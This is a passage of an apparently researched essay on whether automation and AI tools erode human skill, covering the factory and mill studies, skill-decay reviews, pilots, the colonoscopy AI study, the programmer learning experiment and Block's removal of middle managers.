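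At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, all the operators had learned programming, and they did all the editing of programs. They changed the order of operations, added or removed steps, and sometimes restructured a whole program. When an operator was satisfied, the machine punched a corrected tape, a programmer approved it, and it went into the factory's library. One programmer, asked whether he minded people tampering with his work, replied that "the operator knows best".

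The operators at Kongsberg therefore practised correcting the automated plan as part of their normal work, and the next person could use their corrections. Planners at the routing companies described earlier also corrected the software's routes, but they mostly did not record their reasons.

These are only two factories, and Noble calls Kongsberg unusual even for Norway. Its powerful union had hired the government's computing center to study the new technology on the workers' behalf. Noble did not test anyone's skill at either plant. The comparison does show that the machines didn't require the Lynn arrangement. When Noble pressed two managers in Connecticut on why their operators couldn't write programs, they gave a couple of technical reasons and then admitted, "We don't want them to."

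American managers sometimes tried the other approach. In one experiment that Noble describes, machine operators worked without foremen, scheduled their own parts through the shop and got some training in programming. Fewer of them quit or missed work, and they produced less scrap. The company ended the experiment after a few years. It said that extending the workers' bonus to other areas would cost too much, while a union official said that managers were losing control of the workforce.

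### Reading a paper mill from a screen

In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), Shoshana Zuboff studied people whose work had recently moved onto computers. Her sites included three paper mills, a drug company, a bank, an insurer and a telecommunications company, according to the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Computer transformations in the world of workers*. In *What Have we Learned from the Smart Machine?*, Burton-Jones later reconstructed her argument as a cause-and-effect diagram, with quotations for each link.

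Mill operators had judged pulp partly by feeling and smelling it. After computerization they sat in control rooms and watched numbers, and many felt they had lost touch with the process. One said the computer made the job easier but also more complicated, because "you have to know how to read it and what it means". A banker similarly complained that the old banker was a "bloodhound" who could smell an error in the accounts, but nobody could sniff the new technology.

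The operators also gained what Zuboff called "intellective skill", the ability to reason from abstract data, draw explicit conclusions and follow procedures. Those who acquired it could see trends and underlying causes that nobody could have felt by hand. But they first had to know what physical thing each number referred to. Operators who had spent years with the pulp could work that out from experience, while somebody hired straight into the control room would have had to learn it another way.

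Managers could use the same data to teach workers or to replace their judgment, and Zuboff thought they had to choose between the two. In the offices she studied, they mostly chose to automate. Output rose, by 105% in one case, while clerks needed less knowledge and judgment. In the mills, the managers' role became harder to define once operators could read the same figures they did. Some managers resisted letting operators take responsibility for a system that tracked expenses. One operator said that the managers had "a bigger job security problem" and needed to show that they were doing something, so they took over the operators' work on the system.

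Managers could lose knowledge too. At one site a computer system recorded what workers did, and some foremen who used it became less interested in finding out why a worker's figures looked bad. Others altered the data because they didn't trust their own managers to interpret it correctly. More senior managers treated the figures as facts, even when they had reason to doubt them. Zuboff warned that managers who relied on such records could become so cut off from the work that they couldn't recover the older skills even if they wanted to.

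Zuboff watched these workplaces closely for several years, but she chose places that were in the middle of changing, when people were most likely to feel lost. Later researchers have done little to check her theory. Burton-Jones found 186 articles in nine leading journals that cited her book, and 153 mentioned it only in passing. He thought it remarkable that nobody had tested such a well-known theory.

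### The case against deskilling

Many sociologists never accepted Braverman's thesis. In *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987), Paul Attewell disputed both the theory and the evidence for it. According to Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025), others accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, although he had answered that charge in his introduction.

The critics have a good point about whom he compared, because skilled craftsmen were never the whole workforce. When car factories stopped relying on craftsmen, they hired large numbers of machine operators, technicians and clerks. Most of the new workers were less skilled than the craftsmen but far more skilled than the laborers whose jobs were also disappearing. If a factory loses one coach trimmer and ten laborers and gains eleven machine operators, its workforce may well have become more skilled.

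Broader statistics also support the critics. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane used descriptions of American jobs from 1960 to 1998 to show that the industries that adopted computers fastest moved away from routine tasks and toward problem-solving and complex communication. *The Automated Workplace*, a short history of the subject, also reports that early predictions of falling skill proved wrong, but it adds that the first office computers replaced skilled bookkeepers and file clerks with semiskilled machine operators.

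People in the trade also objected to Noble's history of numerical control after he expanded it into the book *Forces of Production* (1984). Kuttner, who ran a tooling firm in Michigan, debated it with Fallows, who had reviewed the book, in letters to the New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that aerospace plants like those in the book had fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines. Most were in small job shops, where he thought the technology had raised machinists "from bee to architect". Fallows praised the book's history but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills people. Kuttner had a business interest in the technology, but his point about job shops is plausible, because in a small shop the same person is more likely to write the program and cut the metal.

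Braverman's answer to the argument from averages was that the rapid growth of industry hid a long decline in skill. Industry was drawing in people from farms, for whom even a simplified factory job required new skills. He thought that people's idea of what counted as skilled work declined as well. He may be right about some trades, but if he can dismiss any rise in measured skill as a lowering of standards, it is hard to see what evidence would count against his thesis.

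### Algorithms in an energy company

The most detailed recent evidence for the critics comes from *Using algorithms to improve knowledge work* (Amaya and Holweg, 2024). Amaya and Holweg followed seven projects in four departments of a multinational energy company, conducting 55 interviews over two years and watching people work for several weeks. Economists had generally expected algorithms to help with routine work and to help much less where people need creativity or social skill.

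Six of the seven projects eventually saved time or money, or reduced risk, and some of these involved highly skilled tasks. In some projects the company replaced a person in a single task and left everything around it alone, and in others it redesigned the whole process. All four attempts at redesign succeeded, but only two of the four single-task attempts did. (One drilling project counts twice, because it failed as a single-task project and succeeded after a redesign.)

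One of the redesigns concerned undersea oil and gas wells. Before fracturing the rock around a well, engineers make a small test fracture and use it to calibrate the main treatment. A mistake can cost millions of dollars, and only a few experts had felt comfortable designing these treatments. The company trained an algorithm to try many calibrations and propose the best match, which an expert then approved or adjusted. Junior engineers could now do the work, using the algorithm as what one colleague called a "crutch". Nobody could explain why the algorithm chose particular settings, but an engineer said an expert could tell a good calibration from a bad one "with one look" at the curves.

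If that's right, an overseer can sometimes judge a result without following how the system reached it, which is a problem for the claim that oversight requires the old expertise. But the experts had presumably learned to judge those curves by calibrating wells themselves. After the change, engineers could no longer learn on the job how each setting affected the pressure, so the company built simulators for them to practise on. Amaya and Holweg did not test whether an engineer trained on a simulator could spot a bad calibration as reliably as the experts could.

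A less ambitious project in the same study involved real coordination. Every week a maintenance scheduler went through manuals and fault logs, asked managers which workers were available, and negotiated with the operations team over when to stop the machines. Spare parts failed to arrive and the plan kept changing, so the job took about four days. The company introduced a standard ranking for repair requests and a small program that produced the schedule from it.

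Amaya and Holweg count this as a success because it saved time. Yet the maintenance workers admitted that they no longer understood how to make the schedule without a computer, so by their own account the company had lost the ability to take over this coordination task. Some of them also worried about what would happen if the one person experienced with the program left.

Amaya and Holweg argue that companies also need to change how people learn and how they check results. The energy company did so in all four redesigns but in only one of the four single-task attempts. Their explanation fits the difference between the drilling engineers and the maintenance workers, but it rests on eight attempts at one company, and the manager overseeing the company's digital transformation helped choose the departments. The evidence about lost skill is also limited because it comes from interviews, and nobody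 asked the maintenance workers to build a schedule by hand.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

The question is hard to answer partly because "skill" has several meanings. Attewell's *What Is Skill?* (1990) describes four schools of sociologists who use the word differently. It also points out that people stop noticing abilities they have fully mastered, which makes those abilities easy to leave out of a job description.

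The skill a job officially requires can differ from the skill of the person who does it. Some of Noble's shops gave the new machines a low job grade but assigned their best machinists to them, so the job was classified as less skilled even though the machinists had lost no skill. At the Finnish accounting firm, the accountants remained responsible for fixed assets but had lost knowledge that their job still officially required. A researcher who looked only at job grades or titles would have misjudged the workers' skill in both places.

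Averages can also hide deskilling. Suppose a transport firm employs 10 dispatchers, whose job is rated 8 out of 10 for skill, and 90 loaders, whose job is rated 2. The average is 2.6. The firm then buys routing software and loading machines. Forty loaders leave, ten technicians arrive in jobs rated 8, and the dispatchers now watch screens, a job rated 5. The average rises to about 3.3, so the firm's jobs do require more skill on average. But nobody there plans routes any more, and the technicians' skills won't help much if the routing software fails while a bridge is closed. This invented example shows how Autor, Levy and Murnane could be right about the economy while a particular company loses the skill it needs in an emergency.

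The two sides also disagree about what causes deskilling. Braverman blamed the way employers under capitalism use technology, and his critics often answer with examples of technology that made work more skilled. Lynn and Kongsberg had the same machines, so examples of deskilling and of more skilled work can both be accurate. But the technology can also limit managers' choices, since record-playback needed a machinist for every new part.

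### Where expertise lasted

None of these researchers tested the same people before and after automation, as others have since tried to do with pilots and doctors. The cases therefore show which conditions accompanied retained expertise, but they can't prove that the conditions caused it.

Expertise lasted best where people still had to correct the system and were allowed to. Machinists had many faults to correct, and at Kongsberg they were also trained and allowed to change the program itself. The operators at Lynn saw the same faults but could do less about them, which probably preserved their knowledge of metal but taught them little about the programs. Some of the mill operators learned to read the new data, but they already had a physical knowledge of pulp that had not come from the computer.

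People reported a loss of skill where a system cleanly took over one task and nobody arranged another way to learn it. The maintenance schedule is the clearest case. The foremen who relied on recorded data lost touch in a different way, because their system gave them less reason to go and ask.

Noble noticed that companies justified numerical control by citing a shortage of machinists while they were shortening or abolishing apprenticeships. Younger workers still learned informally from older ones because they worked at the machines together. If a company keeps only one experienced dispatcher to watch the software, nobody works alongside her to learn the job that way.

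The machinists of the 1970s got much of their practice because their machines were unreliable, and no company will keep its routing software unreliable to give dispatchers practice. The other conditions depend on managers, who can let the dispatcher change the routes, share her reasons with the next person, and give a trainee some of the planning. At Kongsberg the workers had a strong union to insist on these conditions. At the energy company the managers arranged simulators for the drilling engineers, whose mistakes could cost millions, but apparently nothing for the people who scheduled the repairs.

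## How fast do unused skills fade, and do AI tools speed it up?

The energy company's maintenance workers said they could no longer make a schedule without a computer, but nobody tested whether they could. Psychologists have studied other unused skills since the early twentieth century by training people on a task, waiting, and testing them again. Most of the tasks, such as typing, tracking a moving target and inserting a breathing tube, have little to do with coordination.

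### Months without practice

To compare tasks with different scoring systems, researchers express the loss in standard deviations:

$$d=\frac{\text{average after the break}-\text{average just after training}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

If $d=-1$, a person who was average just after training now scores lower than about 84% of people who have just finished it.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of 53 articles on how skills fade without practice. Performance fell by an average of 0.75 standard deviations ($d$ = −0.75) on physical tasks, which need strength or bodily coordination, and by 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which involve solving problems and making decisions. The average trainee therefore fell below about 77% of freshly trained people on physical tasks and 87% on cognitive ones.

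Arthur and colleagues had expected cognitive skills to fade more, because they excluded every study in which people mentally rehearsed the task during the break. Such rehearsal helps with both kinds of task, but more with cognitive ones. A dispatcher who stays on to watch the software could rehearse by working out her own plan before looking at the one on the screen, and might then lose less skill than these averages suggest.

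The review is less helpful on how fast skills fade. Its abstract gives a $d$ of −1.4 after more than a year without practice, but its table gives −1.28, from only three results. The average loss was about 1.0 after one to seven days, 0.65 after one to three months, and 1.0 again after six months to a year. People don't regain a skill by waiting, so the differences probably arose because the studies used different tasks. About 88% of the results came from laboratories.

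*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and much larger review of 457 reports, did estimate a rate. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by 0.06. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Both declines are much faster than the 10% a year in the illustration of the forty planners.

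Those rates cover only skills with a physical component, though. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the newer review, counts making a dish as such a skill, but not reciting the steps of the recipe. By that definition, deciding which van goes where doesn't count either. Most of the people in such studies had also only just learned the task. Earlier reviewers thought the best protection against forgetting was to keep practicing after first getting the task right, and a dispatcher with twenty years' experience has had plenty of that practice.

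Tatel found that accuracy lasted longer on real-world tasks than on artificial ones, and longer on complex tasks than on simple ones, perhaps because people put more effort into learning them. An occasional chance to perform the task also helped. Coordination is a complex real-world task, so skill at it might last longer than the laboratory averages for cognitive tasks suggest. But nearly half of the breaks in Tatel's data lasted a week or less, and the dissertation leaves largely unresolved which types of task skills fade fastest on.

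### Sixteen airline pilots

Airline pilots are much more like overseers than laboratory volunteers are, because they spend most of a flight supervising automatic systems and must take over if those systems fail. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots into a simulator for about five hours each and switched off the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, and each had a copilot who carried out orders but offered no advice.

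The first test measured hand-eye skill. An autopilot moves the controls, and a "flight director" shows the pilot which way to steer. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both switched off, yet most of the 16 still flew well. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude 10% of the time when flying by hand and 2% of the time with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Casner and colleagues described these skills as somewhat rusty but mostly intact.

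The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which tracks the route and moves the aircraft on to each next leg. They had to navigate with radio beacons instead, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, but seven missed the point where they should have broken off the landing. Four of those seven had never set the final course printed on their chart. Three pilots descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without any of these errors.

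The pilots clearly remembered how to work the equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next.

Casner and colleagues also gave the pilots false instrument readings and secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify the fault. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five never checked it against the other altimeters, and all five drifted off their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots came close to a stall, and eight of them set off the stall warning four or more times. Pilots who said their airline had them practise with puzzling readings did no better, possibly because the airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

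A researcher asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can keep these skills if they follow the flight closely while the computer flies it. That is plausible, but people who daydream may navigate worse whether or not a computer is flying.

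The pilots were tested only once, so nobody knows how well they would have done ten years earlier. There was also no comparison group that had flown without automation. Casner and colleagues infer a loss from the pilots' earlier training in these skills. In an older experiment that supports this inference, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained people in instrument flying and tested them again after four months without practice. Their hand-eye skills had largely survived, but their memory for procedures and their awareness of the aircraft's position had not.

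Pilots navigating without the computer have to keep track of the aircraft's position and route in their heads, and correct that picture as the flight goes on. Casner told the news service Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work". A dispatcher with twelve vans does the same kind of work. When the bridge closes, she needs to know roughly where each van is, what it is carrying and which delays will spread, and she has to revise all of it when a driver phones. Her job has no equivalent of steering, the skill that pilots retained well. Pilots also have charts, while she has no written guide to which drivers to believe.

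### Doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence about AI and lost skill comes from four clinics in Poland. In late 2021 they installed software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. As part of a trial, the software then turned on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. It measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after adjusting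 for patients' age and sex.

This is unlikely to be ordinary forgetting, because the 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and feel less responsible for the result. If so, regular practice without AI would not be enough to prevent the problem.

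The fall in the detection rate may have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. More of the patients in the second period were men, which should have raised the detection rate, but the patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Detection rates tended to fall furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if chance had raised some of the autumn rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge all of these problems.

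*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not significantly decline (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

It is also puzzling that doctors using the AI software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had managed without it a few months earlier. Their skill may have fallen far enough to cancel out the software's help. Alternatively, the new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the extra work may have made every examination worse. Budzyń and colleagues favor the first explanation. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software, because the doctors who worked without it in those trials had also been exposed to it.

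Replies included letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and from Levartovsky and Kopylov. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, drew the opposite conclusion from colonoscopy data published by Okumura and colleagues, calling the data a "reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues want randomized trials in which each doctor works both with and without AI. Until someone runs them, the Polish result justifies checking for lost skill but does not prove that skill was lost.

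### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Failure to learn a skill is easier to study than skill fade, because an experimenter can start with people who lack the skill and needs to wait only an hour. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code package for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half had access to an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

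The programmers with AI scored about 50% on average and the others about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code. An overseer of AI-written code needs this skill. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers without AI did better because they ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The machinists who worked with unreliable machine tools in the 1970s got practice in a similar way.

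The assistant harmed some people's learning more than others'. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of AI use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
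| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly better than the programmers who had no AI. Programmers seem to have learned more when they used AI to understand the work than when they used it to avoid the work. But they chose their own patterns, and the curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny. Finding out whether the pattern itself makes the difference would take a new experiment that assigns people to patterns at random.

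The fastest group let the assistant write everything. A manager who saw only finished code and completion times would have thought they were the best of the 24.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did after stricter warnings, and the researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

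Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, notes in its summary that a quiz minutes after the task may not predict long-run skill. Other work suggests a similar effect, however. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, then without it again. Those who had requested help did worse once it was gone, though people who were struggling may have been more likely to request it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis that found, across several studies, that people performed better while they had access to generative AI but did no better than others, and sometimes worse, once they lost it.

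Over longer periods the results are more mixed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people on a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Those whose records suggested AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users whom the researchers could link to the rosters of two elite contests. The researchers think this is because such contests test people without AI, and so admit those who use it to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. If they're right, a company could learn a good deal by occasionally testing employees without the tool.

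### What happens to managers' judgement

Managers are closer to coordinators than doctors or programmers are, but the evidence about managers is much weaker. HR Dive (2026), a news site for human-resources staff, reported that managers who rely too much on generative AI may suffer "epistemic de-skilling", a gradual loss of abilities connected with knowledge. The idea comes from an article in the Academy of Management Review by Lindebaum, Balasubramanian, Ashraf and Haack.

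The article is about practical wisdom, which managers acquire through experience, reflection and dealing with people. According to a University of Bath press release, *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully*, the researchers think managers are most likely to lose this wisdom when they are short of time and use AI as a shortcut. Managers then stop asking questions and seeking other people's views. The researchers also describe the reverse, "epistemic up-skilling", in which managers use AI to challenge their own reasoning. The researchers expect this mainly where managers know they will have to justify their decisions.

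This theory is sensible and would explain how a dispatcher could lose touch with her drivers. The article only proposes the process, though, and does not measure any manager's judgement before and after using AI, even though both the press release and HR Dive call it a study. A related article, *On the Dangers of Large-Language Model Mediated Learning for Human Capital* (2026), describes its argument as a "provocation". *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) similarly argues, without measuring it, that junior staff will lose the work that teaches tacit judgement, and that nobody will notice until a new kind of problem comes up.

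Workers' own accounts come closer to evidence. The recruiters in *Resume-ing Control* (2026) use generative AI to review applications and prepare interviews, which is a kind of managerial judgement. Many said they were reluctant to do tasks by hand or found it difficult. One junior recruiter said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." HR Dive also cites a survey by the technology company GoTo in which half of employees said they depended too much on AI at work.

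However, someone who is reluctant to do a task may still be good at it, such as a recruiter who doesn't want to read 200 résumés. People also judge their own performance with AI poorly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* describes experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. A manager whose judgement had faded might therefore not notice or report it.

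### From the cockpit to the depot

None of these studies tested dispatchers, schedulers or managers both before and after they handed over coordination. None compared people who used AI with people who stopped doing the task either, so it is still unknown whether AI makes skills fade faster than disuse alone.

Even in better-studied fields, long-term comparisons are rare. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) lists the Polish colonoscopy study as a comparison before and after exposure to AI, but several other studies in its table measured people within a single laboratory session or immediately after a decision. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) attributes the shortage to the data that companies and researchers collect on AI adoption, which mostly record how people use skills they already have and contain little information on whether newcomers are gaining skills.

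A parcel company with forty depots could run the missing study. It could first have every dispatcher plan a morning's deliveries by hand, with a bridge closing partway through. It could then install AI planning software at twenty depots and repeat the exercise after six months and after two years. New dispatchers would take the same test, to distinguish skills that faded from skills that were never learned.

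Without such a study, the pilots are probably the best guide to what experienced coordinators would lose. The pilots were weak at following a changing situation and deciding what to do next, which is most of a dispatcher's job. Arthur and colleagues' review also found larger losses on cognitive tasks. Applying the monthly rates to coordinators would be a mistake, because those rates come from recently learned physical skills. The colonoscopy result is the least relevant to coordinators, since spotting a polyp mainly means looking carefully at an image, and the fall may have had nothing to do with AI.

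The result of the programmer experiment probably applies to new dispatchers, and may understate their problem. A programmer who wanted to understand Trio could get the answer from the assistant. A new dispatcher can ask the routing software why it chose a route, but she has to learn from the drivers that the pharmacist fell out with one of them in the spring.

In all of these tests, people also returned to work that had barely changed, whereas a depot's drivers and customers change over time. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 0.94 when the later test was held under the same conditions as the original training, and 2.07 when the conditions differed. The second figure comes from only four results, but it suggests that a dispatcher who has to take over after two years could do worse than the overall averages imply.

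## What do organizations lose when they remove middle managers?

An organization loses knowledge faster when people leave than when their skills fade. Large companies have been removing managers since at least the 1980s, but researchers studying the results have mostly looked at management layers, pay and profits.

A middle manager reports to a superior and manages people who lead others, or links top management to front-line staff. At the parcel company, this might be the regional manager above eight depots, who knows which depot can spare a van in December and which depot manager promises vans but doesn't send them. Delayering removes a level of these managers and usually raises the span of control, the number of people who report to each remaining manager.

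### The case for removing them

Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, and Roelof Botha, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published the essay *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* in March 2026. They treat hierarchy as a way of moving information. In the Roman army, eight soldiers who shared a tent had a leader, ten such groups formed a century under a centurion, and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. Each commander collected information from below and passed decisions down. Dorsey and Botha think one person can effectively lead three to eight others. A large organization therefore needs many layers, and each layer slows the information down.

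Dorsey and Botha concede that companies have tried to move away from conventional management hierarchies before and mostly failed. The retailer Zappos abolished management titles and lost many of its staff. The games company Valve found its flat structure hard to extend beyond a few hundred people, and Spotify moved back toward conventional management as it grew. Dorsey and Botha argue that these companies had nothing except managers to carry information, and that AI can now do it.

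Block would replace its middle managers with a "company world model". Its staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans leave records. AI would use these records to maintain a current picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where the company's resources are. A second model, built from payments data, would describe the customers. Software would then combine Block's services to suit each customer. For example, it might detect that a restaurant is running short of cash before a slow season and offer it a loan, even though no product manager designed that offer. If the software needed a service that Block lacks, the company would learn what to build next.

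Three kinds of job remain. Individual contributors build and run the systems, and the world model gives them the context that a manager used to give. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem that cuts across teams, such as merchants leaving Block in one part of the market. They might have 90 days to solve it and the authority to draw people from several teams. Player-coaches do technical work and help their colleagues improve.

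Dorsey and Botha would have people, rather than the model, handle whatever depends on intuition, cultural context, trust or "the feeling in a room", along with ethical decisions, new situations and cases where a mistake could destroy the company. So they agree that some knowledge never reaches the records, but they claim that a company doesn't need a permanent layer of managers to hold it.

That is more plausible at Block than at the parcel depot, because software developers write down far more of their work than drivers do. Even so, the record may show only that an engineer's task is "blocked", while her manager knows she uses that word for any plan she dislikes. Managers learn such things in the status meetings and arguments over priorities that Dorsey and Botha hope to abolish. Someone who owns a problem for 90 days will learn a lot about it, but perhaps not which teams' estimates to believe.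 This knowledge matters most in the new and dangerous situations that Dorsey and Botha reserve for people.

### What Block has reported since

In February 2026, about a month before the essay, Block announced that it was laying off 4,000 people, around 40% of its staff. In *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*, Munis (2026) quotes Dorsey as saying that AI tools and "smaller and flatter teams" had made a new way of working possible. Dorsey added that the business was strong. Cuts on this scale go far beyond middle management, so Block's later results can't be used to isolate the effect of losing managers.

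Most public information about those results comes from Block's own executives. Dorsey said in August that the company was developing and shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). In October its finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, predicted that AI agents would start to appear on companies' organization charts. She said that agents "need more context" and have to develop over time, and that workers will be responsible for training them (Rogelberg, 2026, *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*). Those workers will need to know the context themselves, and at many companies managers knew it best.

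Block's accounts provide firmer evidence, but about its financial performance rather than the effects of removing managers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports that third-quarter gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.23 billion, and adjusted operating income rose 92%. It attributes the rise in operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, Block's consumer payments app. Shaju and Srivastava's Reuters report, *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026), also credits Cash App, together with steady consumer spending.

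The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), notes that Block spent 11% less on product development than a year earlier while its gross profit grew, and concludes that AI is filling the gap left by the missing staff. But according to Munis, gross profit grew 24% in the last quarter of 2025, before the cuts, so it was growing about as fast before the reorganization as after it.

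This still mildly supports Dorsey and Botha. If the departing managers had held knowledge that Block needed every day, some damage would probably have shown within seven months. But losing knowledge that matters only in an emergency may not affect a company's quarterly results. The Finnish accountants sent out correct tax reports for years after they had stopped understanding them. Block also has a commercial reason to call the reorganization a success, since it now sells its internal AI tools to other companies under the name Builderlab.

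Other large companies are moving the same way, though less radically. Munis reports that Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs partly to remove layers of management and that Meta's AI team has 50 employees for each manager.

### Delayering before AI

Companies were flattening their hierarchies before they had AI to take over managers' work. Rajan and Wulf (2006), in *The Flattening Firm*, studied job descriptions, reporting lines and pay at more than 300 large US firms. Over time, more people reported directly to the chief executive, and fewer levels separated the chief executive from division heads. Division heads who moved closer to the top also got higher pay and larger long-term incentives, which suggests that the changes went beyond formal reporting lines.

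Rajan and Wulf took these changes as a sign that chief executives were delegating authority. But Wulf later argued in *The Flattened Firm* (2012) that firms that remove layers can end up with more control and decision-making at the top. If so, some decisions moved from managers who knew one part of the business well to executives who had to know a little about all of it. Neither work tested whether those decisions got worse.

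A small British study looked more directly at the loss of managers' knowledge. For *Is Flatter Better?*, an Institute for Employment Studies report, Kettley (1995) visited eight organizations that their senior managers believed had become flatter, including a brewer, a government department, a retailer and a financial services company. Managers at several of them doubted that the savings would last, partly because of hidden costs such as a "seemingly unquantifiable loss of experience".

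The financial services company had 720 branches and, until 1993, area offices, many with 30 or more staff. Senior managers believed these offices were stifling local initiative. After deciding in secret, with advice from consultants, they closed the offices and passed responsibility to two regional managers. Branch managers then turned out to need more help making informed decisions than they were getting. The company said it had not noticed sooner because it lacked early warning indicators.

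Some of the old structure then came back unofficially. Area managers were reportedly adding support jobs that didn't appear in the official staff numbers, often by borrowing people from the branches. A personnel manager compared delayering to laying a carpet, where smoothing one part makes "a lump" appear behind you. The unofficial jobs may mean that the area offices had been doing necessary coordination, or that managers like having assistants. Kettley's evidence isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

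The retailer's experience was better. It cut its area managers from 22 to 16 and the levels of management in its stores from six to four. A working party with members from several levels of the company tested the new store structure for a year before it spread, and training was ready on the first day. When a store was short of staff, its manager could now phone a nearby store directly, which was faster than going through area management. Here the stores did the coordinating themselves, and their staff probably already had some of the knowledge it required.

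None of the eight organizations could say how delayering had affected its performance, mainly because they had set no measures beforehand. Kettley interviewed personnel staff and some senior managers, not a representative sample of employees, and concluded that the study was too small to settle whether flatter organizations are better. One engineering company in the study flattened its structure partly by redefining who counted as a manager, and about half of the 900 managers on one site met the new definition. A researcher who counted managers there would have recorded a large drop even if everyone had stayed and kept the same knowledge.

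Kettley also found that the flatter organizations put more effort into measuring performance. With fewer managers between it and the units, head office wanted figures on how each unit was doing. Figures can show that a branch is losing customers, but someone familiar with the branch is more likely to know why.

*Downsizing and Deknowledging the Firm* (Littler and Innes, 2003) uses data on Australian firms in the 1990s to argue that companies that shed staff also lose knowledge. Mollick (2012) found that, in the computer games industry, differences between individual middle managers explained more of the variation in games' revenue than differences between designers did. This is good evidence that middle managers are not interchangeable relays for information. But a manager may raise revenue through talent that would work at any company, and a company can hire a talented replacement more easily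 than one who already knows its people.

### Does AI reduce the number of layers?

*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025), the largest recent study of corporate structure, infers that structure from online résumés by tracking how people moved between jobs at US public companies from 2016 to 2023. If many analysts become senior analysts and few move the other way, the senior job must rank higher. If people move about equally in both directions between two jobs, both probably belong to the same layer.

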